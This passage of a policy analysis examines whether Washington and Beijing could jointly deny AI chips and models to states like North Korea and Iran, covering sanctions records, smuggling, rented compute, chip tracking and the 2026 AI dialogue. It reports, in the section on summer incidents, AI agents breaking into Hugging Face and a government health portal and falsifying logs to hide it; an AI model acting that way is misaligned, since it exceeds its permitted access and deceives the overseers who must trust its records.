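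China never accepted American sanctions on Iranian oil, and it became Iran's main customer in defiance of them. In 2012, when the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, China cut its purchases enough to earn an exemption. Since 2020 the main buyers have been small private refiners, known as teapots, most of which have little business in the United States to lose. Iranian oil made up 13.6 per cent of China's crude imports in 2025, according to ABNA's *Kilang-Kilang Kecil Tiongkok Kesulitan Tanpa Pasokan Minyak Iran*, which draws on Reuters. American penalties have not deterred every large company either. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names the Hengli Group as a leading buyer.

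### Snapback and the 2026 war

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal expected that a permanent member of the Security Council might try to protect Iran, so they designed a procedure, known as snapback, that no veto could stop. Under Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could report that Iran had seriously broken it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. By voting for Resolution 2231, China gave up its power to veto the return of those sanctions.

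Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned on 27 September. China and Russia say the sanctions did not return and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, called the procedure flawed "both legally and procedurally", according to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026). He argued that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal, and that the three European governments had broken their obligations and skipped the deal's process for settling disputes.

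This argument has some force, because when Washington tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, nearly every member of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt. But the Europeans had stayed in the deal, and snapback was designed to work without Chinese or Russian approval. If a major power can reject the result afterwards, an automatic penalty binds that power only as long as it agrees to be bound.

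By the time of that speech, the United States and Iran had been at war for more than six months. Beijing has kept to diplomacy, calling for a ceasefire and free navigation in the Strait of Hormuz. It has also protected Iran from further scrutiny at the Security Council. China and Russia voted against putting Iran's nuclear program on the Council's agenda on 10 September 2026, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. The IAEA's board had just referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years.

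A week later, China and Russia vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of a panel of experts on Iran. The panel had never begun work because the two countries had rejected all eight candidates in April, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The sanctions committee it was meant to serve had no chair and could not meet. Western governments may now set up their own monitoring team, as they did for North Korea, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*.

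Sun also said that Iran should keep its promise not to build nuclear weapons, and that China had "no selfish interests" in the matter. The second claim is hard to accept because China bought so much discounted Iranian oil.

Sanctions did not stop China from importing Iranian oil, but a US naval blockade has since nearly done so. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, report that Washington reimposed the blockade on Iranian ports on 13 July, after a deal to stop the war broke down. Gnana (2026), in *China’s Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*, found that by late August China's imports of Iranian oil had fallen by nearly half since the war began. Business Standard's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil as US blockade cuts off Iran* reports that by November the blockade had almost ended these imports, and the teapots were buying Iraqi oil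 at $11 to $13 a barrel above the world benchmark. Earlier in the year they had bought Iranian oil at $10 or $11 below it. The fall in imports is therefore no evidence that Beijing has started to enforce sanctions.

### Why enforcement rises and falls

One explanation is that Beijing enforces sanctions when it fears a war or American penalties, and stops when relations with Washington worsen. This fits what happened in 2017, when Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", the US Treasury moved to cut the Bank of Dandong off from the American financial system, and Chinese imports from North Korea collapsed. In 2018 Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, which made war less likely, and started a trade war with China. Beijing became less willing to enforce sanctions, but because the meeting and the trade war came in the same year, it is hard to know which mattered more.

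The other explanation is that China never intends sanctions to threaten the survival of a neighbour or partner. The Lowy Institute describes Chinese sanctions as a way to show displeasure without pushing North Korea to the brink of collapse. It also thinks Beijing has been steering legal and illegal trade into routes it can watch and cut off, which increases its influence in Pyongyang. The Quincy Institute adds that a collapse could send refugees across the shared border. The oil pipeline is the best evidence for this view, because China kept crude flowing even in late 2017, when it had most reason to fear a war.

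For North Korea, the two explanations are compatible. China's concern for stability limits how much pressure it will apply, and its fear of war or penalties affects how close it comes to that limit.

China's conduct on Iran is harder to explain by fear or bad relations. In 2026 there was a war and Washington was threatening more sanctions, yet China vetoed monitoring of the existing ones. Relations were improving at the time, and about a week later Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Perhaps enforcing sanctions on North Korea appealed to Beijing in 2017 because it might prevent an attack, whereas in 2026 the attack on Iran had already happened. China also blamed Washington for the crisis and did not want to help it isolate Iran. Better US–Chinese relations might therefore not be enough to make Beijing enforce AI controls against a partner it thought Washington had wronged.

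### What carries over to chips

Resolution 2397 already bans sales of AI hardware to North Korea, because it covers everything in chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code, which include computers and integrated circuits. A Chinese company that sold North Korea even one AI server would break a rule that Beijing voted for and still recognises. The restored sanctions on Iran concentrate on arms, missiles and nuclear goods, and Beijing denies that they are in force. Joint denial of AI compute to North Korea would therefore need no new legal basis, but extending it to Iran would need an agreement that China has so far refused.

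China's record on coal and fuel is only a rough guide to how it would handle chips, because the two kinds of trade differ so much.

| | Coal, fuel and labour | Chinese-made AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Many traders, shipowners and employers | A few designers and factories, and their distributors |
| What $500,000 buys | About 5,000 tonnes of coal, at $100 a tonne | Two servers, at Nvidia's 2025 prices |
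| What outsiders can see | Ships, lorries and dormitories | Almost nothing once the chips leave the factory |
| What a cut-off does to the buyer | Could cause shortages and unrest | Slows its work on AI |

The first and last rows suggest that Beijing would find chips easier to withhold. It could give orders to a handful of companies, several of which depend on state money, instead of policing a land border about 1,400 kilometres long. It already restricts rare earth exports through licences, so its officials know how to control a narrow range of goods. A chip shortage would also not send North Korean refugees into China. These advantages apply less to Nvidia chips already in China, which smugglers and resellers have spread among many owners.

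China's enforcement of a ban on AI chips would be harder to verify than its enforcement of UN sanctions. Investigators could photograph coal ships from above and follow tankers to the North Korean port of Nampo, so they could judge China's enforcement without its help. Servers are small enough to move by van, so Washington would have to rely on Chinese factory and sales records to know whether chips had gone missing. The only UN panels that might have inspected such records for North Korea or Iran no longer operate.

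American penalties would also put less pressure on Chinese chipmakers than they put on ZTE, which could not operate without American parts. Washington has already cut Huawei off from most advanced American technology, so Huawei has less to lose by selling to a sanctioned buyer, like a teapot refinery with no American business. Penalties would work better against companies that still buy from American suppliers, such as Chinese cloud providers.

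China's handling of North Korean computer specialists and their bank accounts is the closest precedent for rented computing power and AI services, and its enforcement there has been poor. A North Korean in Shenyang could rent chips through a Chinese front company without moving anything across a border. Washington could test Beijing's willingness to act, before offering it anything, by asking it to close the teams whose members it has been able to identify since 2024. The teams operate on Chinese territory, UN resolutions already forbid them, and sending about a thousand people home would not endanger the North Korean government.

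## Whether withholding compute withholds the capability

Even if Washington and Beijing both refused to sell a country AI chips, that country might smuggle them, rent them abroad or download a model that someone else had trained. The effect of a joint ban would depend on what the country wanted to do. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running a copy of one may take only a few.

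### Why chips are a good target

Few companies can make advanced chips, and no hostile state could quickly build its own factory. One of ASML's most advanced lithography machines costs $350 million and ships in 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates, according to The Republic of Agora (2024). It also needs extensive support from ASML after delivery, so a smuggled machine would be hard to use.

Large data centres are difficult to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. The estimate is based on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment. The site has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

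Most of the world's compute is already in the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and about 18 per cent is in all other countries combined. China's share looks smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

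China cannot yet replace American suppliers. In the Council on Foreign Relations debate, McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. Epoch AI reached a similar figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei's total would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

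Huawei has had few chips to spare for export. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

A small buyer would not need many chips, though. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirty times the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, would take 100 days on 11,600 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assumed for their treaty. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, equivalent to 8,800 H100s, could in theory do it in a little over four months, though Huawei's less mature software would probably make it slower. China therefore already makes enough chips to supply one determined client, though not enough to supply the world.

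American chip sales to China could increase the number available for resale. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028.

### Smuggling

Chips are much easier to smuggle than the machines that make them. The Republic of Agora notes that 609 H100s fit in one small freight box, so nineteen boxes would hold enough chips for the 10²⁶ FLOP run. The buyer would also need servers, networking equipment and about 24 megawatts of electricity, based on Horinger's ratio of power to computing.

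Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers have taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, roughly a third of all the country's AI compute. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts with allegations in indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find perhaps a quarter of all smuggling. The second estimate is based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells.

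The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Two earlier estimates were lower but in a similar range. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025.

In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it obeys export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching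 China through universities and Southeast Asian traders.

Smugglers have probably taken more than 50 times as many chips into China as the 11,600 in the example. Nvidia has called the known diversion a drop in the ocean, and it is small beside the company's sales. Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled compute is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute.

North Korea or Iran would find it harder to smuggle in chips than Chinese companies do, because China has many rich buyers and its dealers can legally resell chips that Washington restricts. But a sanctioned state could buy from those dealers. Beijing could help by banning sales from China to such states. It is less likely to shut the dealers, because its own AI companies depend on them.

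### Rented computing power

A customer can rent chips without moving them across a border. Renting grew after October 2023, when Washington barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were for a company based in China. Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on chips that others owned. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the ten largest importers, according to the National Law Review.

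The November 2026 rule limits such rentals for companies from China and other restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers who rent through an intermediary, as well as chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to a restricted company. Exporters are expected to keep records showing that the data centre checked who owns its customers. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle the dispute over the government's authority to regulate rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

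The limit is about 750 H100s, which would need more than four years to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run. A customer could rent that many from each of several providers. If the customer split one training run among the providers, the rule would probably treat their data centres as linked and add the chips together. But each provider would see only its own part of the work, and the customer could use a front company to hide that it was behind all the rentals.

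A provider can cut off a customer it has identified, but a customer that has already trained a model can run it elsewhere.

### Open models and distillation

Downloading an open-weight model avoids the cost of training one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. As long as developers keep publishing such models, a country with no large data centres can get most of the capabilities the leading companies had about four months earlier. The gap could be wider or narrower for a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking.

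If Washington and Beijing ended such releases, the gap would begin to grow, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded. Chip controls would still limit how widely they could use them. A few servers can run one copy of a large model for a small team, but a government would need far more to have thousands of copies hacking foreign networks at once.

Distillation would remain possible even if every model were closed. In the Council on Foreign Relations debate, Mallaby pointed out that it saves a developer from paying experts, such as physicists with doctorates, to write and solve training problems for its model. McGuire added that distillation speeds up only part of training and does not reduce the computing power needed to run a model.

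CNAS suggests that distillation may help explain how DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched the performance of OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1's release. It adds that DeepSeek may have learned from informal conversations in Silicon Valley. DeepSeek already had skilled engineers and a capable model of its own, so a terrorist group could not expect to do the same, but a state with a few thousand chips and a downloaded model to start from might be able to.

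### The falling cost of a given capability

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years and 4.1 × 10²³ in five. At $40,000 a chip, enough H100s to finish the training in 100 days would cost about $460 million today, $17 million in three years and $1.9 million in five.

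CNAS cites almost the same rate, a halving every eight months. Its source, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), gives a range of about 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 6 at the slow end of that range and about 150 at the fast end.

| Time for the requirement to halve | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a 100-day run | FLOP needed after five years | H100s for a 100-day run |
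|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,900 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 590 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 510 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 64 |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 430 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 48 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ | 79 | 2.4 × 10²² | 3 |

At the fastest rate, three chips could eventually do what takes 11,600 today, and no export control could stop someone from getting three. At the slowest rate, a country would still need hundreds after five years. The November limit on rentals would also weaken with time. By the end of the third year at the threefold rate, 750 H100s could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in about eight weeks.

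By the same arithmetic, denial would hold back a country with N chips for log₃(11,600 ÷ N) years at the threefold rate, after which it could match the run in 100 days. The delay would be a little over two years with 1,000 H100s and a little over four with 100.

These figures assume that progress continues at its past rate and that the country learns new methods as soon as anyone else does. The wait would be longer if the leading companies kept their methods secret, since a country with few chips could run fewer experiments to discover its own. It would be shorter if the country got newer chips, each of which does the work of several H100s.

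The leading countries would keep advancing during the wait. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A country that caught up with today's models in three years would therefore still be well behind the frontier. That gap is reassuring if the worry is the balance of power, but less so if today's models, or slightly better ones, can already help someone make a biological weapon.

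### Tracking the chips

A location check works by timing a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore receives the proof within 5 milliseconds of sending its message, for example, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 14 milliseconds.

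A slow response does not prove that someone has moved the chip, because the network may be congested. A missing response does not prove it either, because the owner may have switched the chip off. Officials need a register of every chip and its owner to know which unresponsive chips to look for. CNAS (2025) proposed that exporters notify the US Commerce Department whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands. With such a register, officials might have discovered a gap like Megaspeed's when the first chips failed to respond.

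Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100s. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm one another's presence, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid notice.

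Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of detecting the diversion of exported chips. The department could choose location signals or settle for inspections or sworn statements by companies.

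In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections. She argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspection, because owners could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the inspectors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill with few changes. Congress had not yet passed it.

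The chip industry's trade association told Congress in March that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips they have and where the chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 60 times that many in 2026.

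Even a universal system would have gaps. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that timed signals show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and that owners could use AI to fake a video inspection. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass the check even if a North Korean front company were renting it. The system would not show what the chip was computing, and it would not cover Huawei's chips unless Beijing imposed a similar requirement.

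Finding a chip does not disable it either. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. That would let Washington shut down stolen chips, but it would also make foreign buyers more dependent on American permission.

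### How chips compare with uranium and plutonium

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity needed | Roughly fixed; the IAEA's threshold for one bomb is 8 kg of plutonium | Falls as training methods improve | Uranium and plutonium |
| Producers | Plants in more than a dozen countries | Mostly one company in Taiwan | Chips |
| Ordinary customers | Few, and hardly any need bomb-grade material | Thousands of companies | Uranium and plutonium |
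| Physical signs | Radiation | Heat and power use, but only in large clusters | Uranium and plutonium |
| Remote checks | The material cannot report its position | A connected chip can answer a signal | Chips |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years before newer chips outclass it | Chips |
| What it produces | Bombs, each of which needs its own material | A model that anyone with the file can copy | Uranium and plutonium |

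The nuclear comparison is stronger for producing chips than for using them. The United States and its allies control advanced chip production more tightly than anyone controlled uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A cut-off would also hurt more each year, because the target country's old chips would fall further behind new ones, whereas a stock of plutonium stays useful.

AI models trained on the chips are much harder to contain than plutonium. A thief with 8 kilograms of plutonium has material for about one bomb and still has to build it, but someone who steals a copy of a frontier model can use it immediately, given enough chips to run it, and can share it without giving it up.

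### States that want to train their own models

Joint denial would probably delay a state such as North Korea by several years. The state might smuggle enough chips for one large training run, but it would need many more every year to keep up with the leading companies. It would also have to power the chips and keep them working without the manufacturer's help. Assembling them in one place would risk detection, while spreading them out would make training slower and harder.

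China's help would matter most for sources that Washington cannot control by itself, namely Huawei's chips and the Chinese dealers who resell Nvidia's. Without that help, a state friendly to China could get a useful cluster from a very small part of China's supply. The two governments would also have to keep lowering their limits on chips and rentals, perhaps every year, to preserve the delay.

### Groups that need only a copied model

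Withholding chips would do little against a terrorist cell or criminal gang. Such a group can download an open-weight model, or pay for access to a closed one, and rent the few chips it needs from an ordinary cloud company. A limit on chips high enough to allow normal business would not stop it.

Chip controls can still help indirectly if slowing Chinese developers delays the next dangerous open model. A delay would give companies and governments more time to prepare, but third parties could still get the model once it was public. To prevent that, developers would have to withhold dangerous weights, protect them from theft and refuse suspicious customers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that covered only hardware would not require any of these measures.

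## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI and third parties

Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed to withhold AI from anyone. Between May and November 2026 they agreed to hold talks, set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and, by the American account, keep people involved in military decisions. Washington's first stated aim was to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, but the text both sides published in September does not mention it.

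### The protocol promised in May

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the first day, according to AsiaOne, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. The immediate worry was Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed serious flaws in software used by banks and other companies. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt financial markets.

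Such a protocol would have come close to joint denial of AI models to third parties, though not of chips. During the same summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. Bessent also said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". That sounds more like an American standard for others to adopt than a joint one.

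Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' official accounts of the summit and finds that Washington publicized deals, while Beijing publicized a doctrine for the whole relationship. Both called the result stability, but she concludes that they meant different things by it.

### How the summer's incidents changed the subject

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. In one case, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents ran on OpenAI models and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the American government broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

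In these cases the danger came from the leading companies. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Beijing worries less about Chinese developers than about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control. If that is right, the two governments shared a fear, but denying chips to North Korea or models to a terrorist group would do little to reduce it.

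In late August Bessent previewed an agenda for the next talks that still included Washington's original aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. At about the same time, a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions, which many observers took to be Beijing's. The first was that the talks should separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States should show that the same rules apply to American companies before asking China to restrict its models.

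The first condition would be hard to apply to chips, because Washington defends its controls as security policy and Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. The second looks easier to meet. The Center for American Progress points out that Washington had already restricted the release of some American models but exempted Chinese open-weight models from its review system. Washington would therefore be asking Beijing to restrict Chinese open-weight models that Washington itself had not restricted in the United States.

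### What the September texts say

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving them out probably made an alert system easier to agree on, but it ruled out the kind of bargain Mallaby wants, since Washington was not offering to loosen its chip controls.

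Before Xi arrived at the White House, Trump wrote that "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI in general, would be a big topic. He added that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Xi told him on 24 September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". This is close to what Bessent had wanted in May, but Xi did not specify whose misuse he meant, so the phrase could apply to American companies as well as to terrorists.

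The White House published the outcome on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. The passages on AI are almost identical, and both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange by or in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The American version uses the term SI where the Chinese version uses AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

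Neither passage mentions non-state groups, chips, rented compute or open-weight models. The White House did name a third party on a different subject, saying that Trump and Xi agreed Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). About a week earlier, China had vetoed UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, so the two leaders did not agree on enforcement even where they shared an aim.

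Bessent then said later sessions could discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The protocol he had announced in May had become a possible topic.

Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry counts a discussion during the September trade talks as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In the 1960s, by contrast, disarmament officials did most of the work on the NPT. Trade negotiators are well placed to exchange concessions, including on chip controls if Washington is ever willing to negotiate over them. But a breakdown over tariffs or rare earths could also stop the AI talks. The tariff truce was due to expire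 on 10 November, and the two sides extended it by only two months.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

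Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power. The next day Bessent announced their understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Xinhua said Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's reported words are consistent with Bessent's account but do not mention armed forces, so the evidence for a military understanding comes from the American side.

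It is also vague, since an officer might be "involved" by choosing each target or by approving a plan that software had drawn up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but the accounts by VOA and Reuters describe what the two presidents agreed and do not report a separate session.

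In public, Bessent described Chinese models as a danger to the United States, not as something the two governments might restrict together. He told CNBC that any AI attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His claim about attacks is too sweeping, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. He also promised that the proper chip restrictions on China would be in place. At one press conference, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

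### The hotline and the treaty drafts

Some observers have likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). That hotline was actually a teleprinter link, which Washington and Moscow agreed to install in June 1963 after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It let the two leaders reach each other quickly and required nothing of any other country.

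A closer match is a 1971 US–Soviet agreement that required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. Washington and Beijing have not announced any similar definition of what they would have to report to each other about AI.

Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report incidents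 to them. A government might delay sending an alert because it would reveal to a rival that a company had lost control of a model, and possibly how.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. Moscow used the 1963 link to contact Washington on the first day of the 1967 war in the Middle East. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after then House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore the line in November 2023, but the two sides used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Military officials from both countries discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). If Beijing treated the AI channel the way it treated the hotline, it might suspend the channel when relations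 were worst.

In September, Washington and Beijing separately issued nearly identical texts, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their NPT drafts in August 1967. The 1967 drafts set obligations for every country that joined the treaty, whereas the September texts commit the two governments only to talk and to set up a channel.

| Step in 2026 | Does it concern third parties? | Closest Cold War counterpart |
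|---|---|---|
| Protocol announced in May | Yes, non-state groups | The early exchanges about an NPT, before the two sides had a text |
| Incident channel | Only if a third party causes the incident | The 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on accidents |
| AI dialogue | Perhaps, as a future topic | The regular US–Soviet consultations on nonproliferation, but with a much vaguer subject |
| Shenzhen understanding | No | The contacts over coded locks, which also concerned each side's control of its own weapons |

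### First steps or crisis management

Officials and analysts on both sides have presented the talks as a beginning. Bessent said in September that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). In the same article, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, says the alert system sets a precedent other countries may follow. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

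Nuclear history gives this view some support, because the hotline came five years before the NPT. The incident channel could also help against third parties without a new treaty. Sisson divides the incidents it might handle into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. If a criminal gang used a stolen model to attack hospitals in both countries, the two governments could use the channel to compare evidence. To prevent such attacks, they would have to agree on how companies should guard their models and which customers to refuse.

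But the hotline did not produce the NPT, which Washington and Moscow could agree on only after settling their dispute over the Multilateral Force. The nearest equivalent today is the dispute over chips, which Greer kept out of the talks.

Chris McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation, but he thought the talks could still help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about those risks. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) had similarly concluded that strategic competition was unchanged. Bessent likewise said in November that the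 military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

The record so far fits the sceptics' reading better. The two governments have agreed to communicate about dangers their own systems might create, but their agreements don't cover chips, rented compute or open-weight models. The main evidence for the more hopeful view is the May protocol, which is known only from American officials' statements.

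Even if both governments wanted to go further, they would disagree about the form of an agreement. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", so a bilateral deal is the kind he would most likely accept. Beijing is willing to hold bilateral talks but wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Before the talks began, Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). An American request to restrict Chinese open-weight models would probably strengthen that suspicion.

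Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they named even one AI capability that both countries would keep from non-state groups, they would go further than the September texts.
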